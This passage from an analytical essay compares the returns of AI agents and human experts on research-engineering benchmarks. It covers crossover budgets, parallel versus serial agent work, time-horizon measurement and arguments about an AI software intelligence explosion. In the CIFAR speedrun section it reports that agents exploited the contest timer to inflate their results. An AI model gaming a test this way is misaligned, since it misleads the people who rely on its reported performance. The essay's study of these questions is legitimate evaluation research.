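In the example this is about $1,350. For that amount, the agent picks 22% of the apples. People would need about $2,510 to pick the same share, so the agent saves about $1,160. However large the total budget, the lab should spend no more than $1,350 on this agent and the rest on people.

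Afterwards, people keep picking about 10% of the remaining apples with each $1,000, the same rate as without the agent. So in this model, a new agent moves progress forward once but doesn't permanently speed it up. The next jump comes when a better agent can reach higher branches.

### Testing the apple-picking model

METR draws three predictions from the model. Agents should do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. Earlier human work on a problem shouldn't change how an agent compares with people, but earlier agent work should.

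The last two follow from the formula. Earlier human spending shrinks both terms by the same factor, so low apples are still 30% of those left. Earlier agent spending shrinks only the first term, so after $2,000 of agent work in the example, low apples make up about 5% of those left. People would then make faster progress than the agent from the first dollar, and the agent's horizon would be zero.

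#### Small and large budgets

RE-Bench and *PaperBench* both fit the first prediction, but they support it only weakly, because Cunningham and Shetty already knew about such crossings and cite RE-Bench's curves as an example of the shape they had in mind. METR's NanoGPT runs are a better test because they came later. They mostly showed quick early gains followed by slow ones.

Many other models of agent progress would also predict a crossing. METR describes the newer agents' progress as roughly log-linear into the thousands of dollars, meaning that each doubling of spending added about the same gain. People would eventually overtake such an agent too, since doubling their spending doubles their gain. But an agent on a log-linear curve never runs out of improvements to find, so a lab with enough money could keep buying them at ever higher prices. GPT-5.5 gained 0.02 points from its last $7,100,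 which looks more like an agent that has run out, though one run isn't enough to be sure.

#### Earlier human work

Testing the second prediction would require starting the same agent from several points in a history of purely human work. METR's runs from record 12 could have provided the early starting point, but the models knew about later records, which spoiled those runs.

The speedrun's history gives some reason to doubt this prediction. The cost of each 1% improvement rose from about $200 to $2,500 as the imported ideas ran out, whereas it would have stayed the same if people had picked improvements at random. By the LLM judge's estimate, inventions also took about eight times as much effort per 1% as imports. People evidently took many of the easy improvements first. If agents find those same improvements easy, an agent that starts late will compare worse with people than one that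 starts early.

Human work can also have the opposite effect. A new kind of model architecture comes with new settings to adjust, which gives agents more to do. Cunningham and Shetty mention this effect of human discoveries but leave it out of their model.

#### Earlier agent work

A contest to train an image classifier quickly offers a rough test of the third prediction. The classifier has to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the fastest solution, by the company Hiverge, which took 1.98 seconds. When they started from the previous record of 2.59 seconds, they seemed to improve on it by about 23%.

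Hiverge builds AI agents for research, and one of them helped set a NanoGPT record. If an agent also wrote Hiverge's CIFAR solution, the apple-picking model predicts this result, because the agent would already have found the easy improvements. But it's unclear how Hiverge produced the solution, and much of the difference has a simpler explanation. Fulcrum had made the older solution's training schedule longer than necessary to make sure it reached 94% reliably, and most of the two models' gains came from shortening the schedule again. Some of the apparent gains also came from exploiting the timer.

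Fable 5 improved on Hiverge's solution by 7.6%, after Fulcrum removed the gains that came from cheating. It trained on smaller versions of the images at first, a technique already common in other image-training contests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had both considered the same idea without trying it, so how hard an improvement is to reach may depend partly on which ideas an agent tests.

#### How high agents could reach in 2026

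Cunningham and Shetty give two different estimates of what agents could add to a well-optimized program in March 2026, one of about a week of professional work and the other of around a month. METR's later runs suggest a smaller contribution on NanoGPT, where the highest horizon was $3,300, or 22 hours of work at $150 an hour.

NanoGPT may be a hard test for agents. Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining to have relatively few easy improvements, because it takes a long time to find out whether a change works at scale. Record 78 also included improvements by agents, which should shorten the horizon under the third prediction. Agents have done better elsewhere. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let one work for about two days on training a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut the training time by around 11%. Karpathy said he hadn't found these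 improvements himself, though he didn't consider them groundbreaking.

The model also leaves out people who use agents as assistants, which is how many researchers work. METR expects a person who uses agents well to outperform a person or an agent working alone, but cites evidence that AI help can make people slower. METR's *Notas de investigación* lists a pilot study in which researchers had eight hours to speed up a finetuning script with help from either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6.

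### Whether agents are cheap

Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that if agents can do a task at all, they can generally do it more cheaply than people.

If so, a lab could get a lot of value from agents while spending little on them. Let $V(E)$ be the value the lab gets from spending $E$ dollars. It should stop at the amount $E^*$ where one more dollar adds only one dollar of value, so that $V'(E^*)=1$. The elasticity, which is the percentage rise in value from a 1% rise in spending, is then

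$$\varepsilon=V'(E^*)\,\frac{E^*}{V(E^*)}=\frac{E^*}{V(E^*)}$$

With an elasticity of 0.1, the lab would get $10,000 of value from $1,000 of spending on agents. If human work has an elasticity of 0.5, the same value from people would cost $5,000. Agents would then account for half the value but only a sixth of the spending, so anyone who judged their importance by their share of the lab's budget would underestimate it by a factor of three.

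The opposite worry is that agents' best results depend on spending more than most customers would accept. METR's time-horizon tests don't rule this out, because they measure what a model can do regardless of cost. METR quotes Kwa and colleagues as saying that they gave models enough tokens "to reach a plateau in success rate".

Suppose that for $5 an agent can do a task that takes an engineer one hour, but that it needs $600 to do a four-hour task at the limit of its ability. Its cost per hour of human work is $5 for the first task and $150 for the second. A reader would conclude from the first task that agents cost a tiny fraction of what people do, and from the second that they cost about the same.

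Total spending per task is also a poor guide. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why it has risen: models now complete larger tasks, which would also have cost more with people, and they use more computing power relative to the human cost of the same task. If an agent's bill rises from $15 for a one-hour task to $150 for a ten-hour task, the agent still costs a tenth as much as an engineer at $150 an hour. If the bill for the one-hour task itself rises to $150, the agent is no longer cheaper than the engineer.

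The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running models will be a lasting economic burden, because a developer pays to train a model once but someone pays for every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. They could both be right, since Gundlach and colleagues, whom METR quotes, found that a fixed level of performance becomes dramatically cheaper over time while the best performance available keeps requiring more money. The falling price helps a user who is content with last year's results, but it may not help a lab that wants its agents to work at the frontier.

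Even for a single model on a single task, whether AI is cheaper than people may depend on how much is spent. After $160 of spending, GPT-5.5's gain on NanoGPT had cost 40% of what METR estimates people would have charged for it. By $2,300, the gain had cost as much as the estimate for people, and by $9,400, four times as much. This is hard to reconcile with Cunningham's claim that few tasks lie between cheap and impossible, since most of GPT-5.5's spending fell in that range.

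## What the crossing shows about parallel and serial work

The crossing on RE-Bench looks like evidence about machine-learning engineering itself, and not only about the agents and experts that METR tested. If it were, a lab could use it to predict what thousands of agents would achieve. The argument would run like this:

1. Agents score higher when they split a time budget into many short runs.
2. So independent attempts can do part of the work.
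3. People's scores keep rising as they get more hours.
4. So another part of the work is serial.
5. A thousand agents would therefore finish the first part almost at once and then get stuck on the second.

Step 2 is mistaken because repeating a job is different from dividing it. When sixteen agents each spend half an hour on a training script, every agent does the whole job, and METR keeps only the best script. If one agent speeds up the data loading and another speeds up the optimizer, the winning script contains only one of those improvements. A gain from best-of-16 shows that results vary between attempts, which can happen even when the work is entirely serial. In chess, for example, each move depends on the position left by the previous one, but a weak player is still more likely to beat a strong one at least once in sixteen games than in a single game.

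Step 4 has a similar problem. Beyond eight hours, RE-Bench's human scores come from keeping the best of several people's attempts, so that part of the human curve shows a gain from parallel work. Between two and eight hours, the same people kept working, but some of their progress may have come from getting to know the code. One NanoGPT contributor told METR that his first record took about 70 hours, mostly spent learning the program and the submission process, and that his last took about ten minutes, which he didn't consider typical. Because he was new to the contest, the 70 hours don't show that the improvement itself needed that many hours of sequential steps.

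### Task or worker

METR gave people and agents the same tasks, so the tasks alone can't explain why more hours helped one group more than the other. Restarting helps an agent that tends to get stuck, and a long attempt helps a person who needs 90 minutes to get going, whether the work can be split up or has to be done in sequence.

Researchers could test whether the tasks need long chains of steps by comparing many short human attempts with a few long ones. If the best of 64 half-hour attempts matched the best of four eight-hour attempts, the tasks wouldn't need long chains. Low scores on the short attempts could just reflect the time people need to learn the code, so it would help to let everyone study it first. Nobody appears to have tried this on RE-Bench.

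Another test would compare one person's 32-hour attempt with four people's eight-hour attempts. *PaperBench* comes closest, since its participants kept improving past 24 hours, but it didn't compare them with several people dividing the same number of hours.

Researchers can also keep the tasks the same and change the agent. At the UK government's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. They counted a task as solved if any of the runs solved it. The table shows the averages for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026:

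| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

How much splitting helps depends on both the task and the model. Splitting helped a lot on questions that models answered without tools, and much less where they had to build up work in a persistent environment. Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

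Newer models solve more tasks in a single run, which leaves fewer for extra runs to solve. This could shrink the gain from extra runs towards zero, but not below it. The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems, though, and none of the five benchmarks tests machine-learning research.

Two studies of longer optimization work offer another comparison. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, used GPT-5.6-terra for most tasks and GPT-5.5 for the hardest two. Both compared one agent that spent a whole budget with four independent agents that divided it, and they had three tasks in common:

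| Task | Effect of splitting in Tan and colleagues | Effect of splitting in Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014 | Score 21% higher | Score 13% lower |
| Frontier-CS problem 171 | Score 10% higher | Score 5% higher |
| Kernel for a simulated processor | 14% fewer processor cycles | Score 2% higher |

Splitting helped DeepSeek more than the other models on all three tasks. The studies also used different scaffolds and budgets and had only a handful of runs per task, and the 13% drop is well within the normal variation between runs. Still, anyone who inferred the structure of these tasks from DeepSeek's results would have greatly overestimated how much splitting helped the other models.

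### Fresh starts and shared results

An agent might stall because the rest of the work requires an understanding that takes many hours to build. If so, a new agent that took over its solution should do worse than the original. Tan and colleagues tested this on the AtCoder contest, in which a program must find good solutions to a hard puzzle. They took runs that had stopped improving and allowed 30 more proposals per agent, either from the same agents or from new ones that started with the best program so far and no record of how the old agents had found it.

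| Who was working | Gain if they continued | Gain with a fresh start | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 and $3.44 |
| Four independent agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 and $13.97 |
| Four agents that could see each other's programs | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 and $15.32 |

The fresh agents did better than the old ones, which shows that more progress was possible and the old agents were failing to make it. The fresh agents also cost about half as much, because a model has to process a long history again at every turn. The sizes of the gains are uncertain, especially the 9.2%, because each condition had only three repetitions.

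This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that erasing an agent's memory usually made its next version worse. But they interrupted agents around the middle of a run and measured one step, while Tan and colleagues waited until progress had stopped and then allowed 30 proposals. Memory may well help an agent take its next step but later keep it from trying something very different.

The fresh agents also worked serially. Each round started from the best program of the previous round, so improvements accumulated even though no agent worked through every round. RE-Bench's short runs each began with both a fresh memory and the original starting code, and it's quite possible that only the fresh memory helped.

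Cai and colleagues tried to separate these effects on 11 tasks. They sometimes cleared an agent's conversation but kept its files ("flushing"), and sometimes ran four continuations side by side and kept the best ("forking"). On a scale where 0 is the worst result on each task and 1 is the best, a single long run averaged 0.45. With the same total budget, flushing raised the average to 0.55, forking raised it to 0.57, and using both raised it to 0.71.

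Four independent attempts averaged 0.54 on the full set of 13 tasks, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.78 for forking and flushing together. The one exception was a code-breaking task on which a single long run did best, scoring 155, compared with 145 for forking and flushing and 141 for independent attempts. Some tasks may need one agent to stay with a line of thought.

Tan and colleagues' version of nanochat is the most relevant of these tasks to research engineering. Agents edit a script that trains a small language model for five minutes. Four independent agents reached an average error of 0.980, the same as one agent. Four agents that saw each other's scripts and started afresh three times reached 0.961.

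#### How much sharing adds

Ten agents that share results have the same total time as ten that don't, so any difference comes from the sharing. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including GPU kernels, machine learning and formal proofs. Teams of ten could post notes to a forum, with no manager or assigned roles. On eight of the 12 tasks, an average team beat the best of ten independent agents. On a task about classifying the points in a network, for example, the team scored 79.0 and the best independent agent scored 69.1.

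On the same task, adding a second agent raised the average score much more than giving a lone agent more time. Doubling a lone agent's session from six hours to 12 raised the score from 52.0 to 52.7, while using the same 12 hours for two agents that shared notes raised it by 5.4 points.

On all four tasks where the researchers tried a team of 100 agents, it did worse than a team of 64, and ten separate teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. Agents copied each other's best solutions quickly, which pushes a large team towards a single approach. But the forum may have made this worse, because in teams of 64 or more its index showed only new and unread posts. The researchers also did at most five runs at each of these sizes.

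Sharing can make an even bigger difference when a task has stages. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with six to ten levels each and no instructions. Players have to carry what they learn on one level into the next. Teams of five agents solved 8.0% of the games, while five independent agents solved 2.2%. Matching the team took 33 independent agents.

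On one game, none of 64 lone agents succeeded, but teams of five won 65% of the time. Luck can't explain this difference, because even if a lone agent had a 4.6% chance, about the highest that is plausible after 64 failures, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only about 21% of the time.

The advantage had limits. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents and were behind until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench, where agents can't easily tell which partial solution is better, two agents that communicated did no better than two that didn't.

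### Four features that affect parallel work

These results suggest asking four things about a task before running many agents on it: how fast feedback arrives, whether the agent can see a score, whether separate gains add up, and whether one insight makes the rest possible.

Fast feedback lets an agent make progress in a short run. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, ten runs overtook one on HealthBench at a total budget of about 23,000 tokens, or 2,300 per run. On SWE-Bench Pro, each run needed at least 2.3 million tokens before splitting the budget gave better results. A visible score lets someone pick the best attempt and lets agents decide whose work to build on. If gains add up, agents that share their work can combine them, whereas picking the best of several independent attempts discards every other agent's gains. If the rest of the progress depends on one insight, more attempts raise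 the chance that some agent finds it, but the others can add little after that.

| | Tuning a GPU kernel | Predicting settings for a large run | Finding why a script gives wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Seconds or minutes | Fast for small runs, none from the large one | Anything from seconds to a full training run |
| Visible score | Yes | No | Often only a pass or fail at the end |
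| Gains add up | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| One insight unlocks the rest | Sometimes | Partly | Usually |

#### Tuning a GPU kernel

Optimizing a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU, is close to the ideal task for parallel attempts because an agent can time each version and many improvements are compatible. One agent might remove an unnecessary write to memory while another finds a better way to divide up the data, and the final program can use both. But if someone then finds a better algorithm, much of that tuning may become useless.

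Sharing usually helps agents write faster kernels. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared groups of four agents on four kernel tasks with two models. Sharing produced faster kernels than independent work in five of the seven cases where both succeeded. When the agents also had specialised roles, the kernels were faster in all seven, by 1.9% to 27.5%. Wang and colleagues tested 100 agents and found that teams of ten beat independent agents by 40% and 33% on two kernel tasks but lost by 8% on a third, so the effect can differ even between tasks of the same type.

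#### Predicting the best settings for a large run

The small training runs in RE-Bench's Scaling Law Experiment are easy to do in parallel because none depends on another's result. Parallel attempts at the whole task are far less useful, because sixteen agents would produce sixteen predictions and nobody could tell which was best without doing the large run.

Picking the winner by its final score, as best-of-16 does, therefore gives a result that a lab couldn't get in practice. The lab could instead average the sixteen predictions, which would cut the typical error to a quarter if the errors were independent. Averaging wouldn't remove a mistake that all sixteen agents made.

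Such a mistake is quite likely, because small runs can mislead everyone in the same way. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as models grow. Small experiments would understate the benefit of those innovations and overstate the benefit of tricks that work only at small scale.

#### Finding why a training script gives wrong results

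Suppose a script worked last month and one of 64 changes since then broke it. A single engineer can find the faulty change with six tests in a row, each time testing the version halfway through the remaining changes. Seven engineers can test seven evenly spaced versions at once, which narrows the search to eight changes, and then find the faulty change in a second round.

| Engineers | Rounds | Total tests | Speed-up |
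|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| 63 | 1 | 63 | 6 |

The engineers have to divide the tests and compare results. If seven of them each did the same search independently, each would need six rounds and find the same fault. The 63 engineers finish six times as fast as one engineer but use more than ten times as many tests.

Most faults are harder to find than this, because nobody has a list of possible causes or even knows that something is wrong. For example, the NanoGPT program had been ignoring a setting for months, but it still trained a model in a competitive time, so nobody looking at the score had reason to suspect a fault.

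### Amdahl's law and the exponent λ

Two standard formulas estimate how much faster a job goes with more workers. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, is about a fixed job. If a share $f$ of the work is serial and the rest divides evenly among $N$ workers, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{f+\frac{1-f}{N}}$$

If a job takes one agent ten hours and 20% of it is serial, 100 agents still need two hours for the serial part, plus about five minutes for the rest. That makes them 4.8 times as fast as one agent. The speed-up can never exceed fivefold, however many agents there are.

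The formula assumes that the serial share is a fixed property of the job, that the rest divides perfectly, and that coordination takes no time. None of these assumptions holds for research. The bug search has no fixed serial share, because engineers can replace sequential steps with extra tests. An agent may also choose a different method when it has more help.

The other formula comes from economic models of growth. Let $A$ be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of training algorithms, and $L$ the number of researchers. A common version of the model is

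$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the rate of progress, $c$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If $\lambda$ is 1, 100 times as many researchers make progress 100 times as fast. If it is 0.4, they make progress only $100^{0.4}$, or about 6.3, times as fast, because they duplicate work or get in each other's way.

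| Copies | Speed-up if 20% of the work is serial | Effective number if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 39.8 |

Amdahl's law predicts more progress than $\lambda$ with ten copies but far less with thousands, because $\lambda$ puts no upper limit on progress. With $\lambda$, every doubling of the workforce adds another 32%, even when there are already a million researchers.

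Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that however many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. He proposes that the tools for dividing and combining research limit how many researchers can be useful at once. Unlike the limit in Amdahl's law, this one rises as the tools improve.

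#### What value λ should have

The evidence for any particular $\lambda$ is weak, and the value of 0.4 used here is illustrative, not measured. METR uses a version of the model that counts effort in full, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to 1. Its NanoGPT data suggest that $\beta$ was close to zero over the period it studied, since a 1% gain kept taking about the same amount of labour. But those data cover total hours, not how many people were working at once, so they can't show whether $\lambda$ is 1 or much lower.

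Past growth doesn't settle the question either. In the model, when progress is steady, $\lambda$ times the growth rate of the number of researchers equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of the technology. If the technology grows twice as fast as the number of researchers, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ fit, but so do $\lambda=0.4$ and $\beta=0.2$. If the number of researchers then suddenly rose 100-fold, progress would at first be 100 times as fast with the first pair of values and 6.3 times as fast with the second.

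*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the data and models behind such estimates are flawed, and that this is a central reason experts disagree so much about how fast AI could improve itself.

#### Why best-of-k doesn't measure λ

The rate at which agents' RE-Bench scores rise as METR adds runs is not a measure of $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ describes researchers whose discoveries accumulate, while best-of-k keeps only the discoveries in the winning run. Sixteen runs that each found a different, compatible improvement would score no higher than sixteen that found the same one.

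With normally distributed scores, each doubling of the runs in best-of-k adds less than the one before, so a value of $\lambda$ fitted to small numbers of runs would be too high for large ones.

To say how much faster ten agents are than one, a researcher has to know how long one agent would take to match their score. In Wang and colleagues' classification task, the best of ten agents scored 69.1 after 12 hours, while a lone agent gained only 0.7 points in its last six hours. At that rate, the lone agent would need about 140 more hours to catch up, and it might never do so. The ten agents would therefore seem more than ten times as fast as one, which implies a $\lambda$ above 1, but that value would mostly reflect how badly a lone agent stalls.

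### Parallel attempts compete for experiments

Copying an agent doesn't copy the GPUs it needs. In METR's NanoGPT runs, where experiments made up most of the cost, each agent had 32 GPUs. Testing one version takes eight GPUs about 85 seconds, so 32 GPUs can run at most about 170 tests an hour. METR told agents to confirm a promising version with eight tests, so an agent could confirm at most about 21 versions an hour. If 100 agents shared the same GPUs, each could confirm only one version about every five hours, even if they ran no other experiments.

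Giving every agent its own GPUs avoids the queue, but each agent's experiments still cost money. If a run costs $10,000 and 80% of that goes on experiments, 100 runs cost $1 million, and they would still cost $800,000 if the model were free.

This may exaggerate the problem, because METR thinks its agents ran many unnecessary experiments. Contributors it interviewed said people in the contest mostly worked on a single GPU and used all eight only for final tests. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But NanoGPT is a tiny model. METR notes that testing whether a change to pretraining helps a frontier model can cost millions of dollars in compute, and at that price a lab can't afford to let every copy test its own idea.

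More GPUs also can't shorten every experiment. Trammell points out that a training run includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. A lab with more hardware can start more runs at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner.

### From RE-Bench to AI takeoff

Writers on AI takeoff, the possibility that AI rapidly speeds up its own development, often base their arguments on how many copies of an AI could be run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, and that this will make progress much faster.

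The speed-up depends on how well the copies work together. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective computing power might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each more capable and thinking four times as fast. The extra copies alone would count as 1,000 times the effort if $\lambda$ is 1, and about 16 times if it is 0.4. If 20% of the work is serial, they would speed it up less than fivefold. Faster thinking does shorten serial work, but it doesn't shorten the time an agent waits for a training run to finish.

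RE-Bench doesn't show which of these numbers is closest. METR kept only the best of the short runs, so their success doesn't show that a thousand copies would do the work of a thousand researchers. The agents' poor results at 32 hours also don't prove that a fixed share of the work is serial, since a different model, a fresh memory or shared results might have helped them keep making progress.

METR uses the crossing more carefully. It cites RE-Bench and *PaperBench* as evidence that the returns to spending on agents currently diminish faster than the returns to spending on people. METR adds that if this stopped being true across all of frontier AI research, that research would count as automated by many definitions. The claim about returns is about workers, so it doesn't depend on any view of how much of the work is serial. It's a fair reading of both tests for the agents they covered, although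 RE-Bench supports it less well beyond eight hours.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post about Cunningham and Shetty's model, claims that one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents aren't as good as two humans. RE-Bench's larger budgets come close to testing this, because METR raised both the human and agent scores by adding attempts. In the apple-picking model, agents fall behind because they run out of improvements they can reach. People also differ from one another more than copies of an AI model do, which would make a second person worth more than a second copy even if agents could reach every improvement.

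Trammell argues that the effect of automating research depends on whether the tools for coordinating it improve as fast as the number of automated researchers grows. If they do, the usual predictions of explosive progress hold. If they improve more slowly, progress either explodes more slowly or settles at a higher but steady rate. He writes that this question "has barely been studied" and suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as NanoGPT for a fixed period, to see when extra agents start duplicating work.

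Wang and colleagues' teams of up to 100 agents are an early version of that experiment, though on other tasks and with a fairly small model. A version on NanoGPT would also have to specify whether each agent has its own GPUs or all agents share a fixed number. The first setup would measure how well agents coordinate, and the second would show what a lab gains by running more copies without buying more hardware.

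## Whether the crossing point moves as agents improve

The models in the original RE-Bench comparison date from 2024, and their successors are much more capable. People might still overtake the newer models at about the same time budget, because an agent can get faster at the start of a task without getting better at the end.

### Three possibilities

The crossing point could stay put, move to larger budgets, or disappear because agents' returns no longer fall faster than people's. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model helps to show which kind of improvement would lead to each outcome. In that model, an agent can find only a share $\lambda$ of the possible improvements, while people can find all of them, at a rate of $r_H$ per dollar. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the exponent in the growth model.) People overtake the agent when they have found about that share themselves, at a budget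 of about

$$x\approx\frac{1}{r_H}\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

The agent's own speed doesn't appear in the formula. The table starts from the earlier example, in which people find about 10% of the improvements with their first $1,000, and then changes the agent:

| Share of improvements within the agent's reach | Agent's speed compared with people's | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 times | $3,400 |
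| 30% | 20 times | $3,560 |
| 60% | 10 times | $9,160 |
| 90% | 10 times | $23,000 |
| 100% | 10 times | None |

Doubling the agent's reach nearly triples the crossing point, while doubling its speed barely moves it. An agent that can find everything people can, and find it faster, stays ahead at every budget. As reach approaches 100%, each equal gain moves the crossing point further than the last, so steady progress in what agents can do could look like a sudden jump.

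Researchers could tell the three possibilities apart by testing successive models on the same tasks at the same range of budgets. If the crossing point does not move, newer agents will improve sooner but level off at about the same score. If it moves, they will level off at a higher score, which people need more time to beat. If it disappears, agents will lead even at the largest budgets, and extra money spent on them will keep raising scores at least as much as the same money spent on people.

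Researchers can't distinguish a crossing point that has moved past the end of the human attempts from one that has disappeared. If the human attempts last eight hours and an agent is still ahead at the end, people might overtake it at 20 hours or never. As agents improve, researchers therefore need longer and more expensive human attempts to find out whether and when people overtake them.

METR's NanoGPT runs are the most direct evidence. Expenditure horizons rose from zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to $3,300 for Opus 4.8, which fits a crossing point that moves outward, but METR ran each model only once. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain less from splitting their budget, which also fits an outward move because it suggests that long runs are becoming less of a weakness.

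*TasteVal* (2026) offers another hint by comparing AI systems with human experts on research taste, the judgement that goes into choosing and designing experiments. It tracks multipliers for computing power and performance. At a budget of 40 GPU-hours, the compute multiplier has recently doubled every 1.7 to 5.0 months (95% interval). The doubling time is shorter at larger budgets, so models have been improving faster there, which would push a crossing point outward. But the estimates for every budget from 10 GPU-hours up fall within the interval for 40, so the difference may not be real except at very small budgets.

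The performance multiplier doubled much more slowly, about every 13.5 months. The two rates can differ this much when returns diminish. If doubling a result takes 16 times as much computing power, an agent whose results are twice as good has in effect multiplied its computing power by 16. For the same reason, a small rise in the score at which an agent levels off can shift its crossing point by a large dollar amount.

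### What the time horizon measures

The best-known measure of agents' progress is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. It differs from a crossing point, but the two are easy to confuse because both can be given in hours.

For most tasks, METR pays experts to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

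$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ reflects how capable the agent is, and $\beta$ is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. When $p$ is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. If $\alpha=7$ and $\beta=1$, the agent's horizon is 128 minutes for a 50% chance of success and 49 minutes for an 80% chance.

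The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

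The horizon isn't a crossing point either. METR records whether the agent passes each of many tasks of different lengths, rather than raising the budget on a single task, so the horizon doesn't show what a person would achieve with another day on the same task. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that the agent matches people, because METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times.

An agent can also have a long time horizon but score poorly on RE-Bench, as OpenAI's o3 did.

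Still, there is reason to expect a connection. METR avoids tasks that people could easily divide among themselves. For example, it counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its long tasks are typically serial work, such as debugging a complex system. An agent that gets better at such tasks can probably also make progress for longer on a research-engineering task, which would move the crossing point to a larger budget.

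An agent's time horizon is not enough on its own to calculate how far the crossing point would move. Estimating how much an agent speeds up its users is hard for a similar reason. In a note on the time horizon's limits, METR (2026) explains that such an estimate requires knowing how long people take on tasks of various lengths with the agent's help, and would need much richer data, such as screen recordings.

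### How reliable the trend is

The horizons of the newest models are also very uncertain. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't, and by early 2026 it was running short of hard ones. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

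With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some of these horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

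Lee gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. Most of that tenfold increase falls in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder. The rise from 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours falls outside that range, so the recent gains probably represent more progress than they appear to on the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their estimates predicted models' success on held-out data better than METR's method did. Another problem is that METR had no valid measurement of human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

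*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable statistical models fit METR's data about equally well. The models give similar estimates of past progress but very different forecasts. Using the horizon to predict when people will stop overtaking agents is therefore difficult, both because its future is unclear and because it measures something else.

### Longer tasks and harder judgements

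METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026. In the new post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold per year, compared with eightfold if it doubles every four months.

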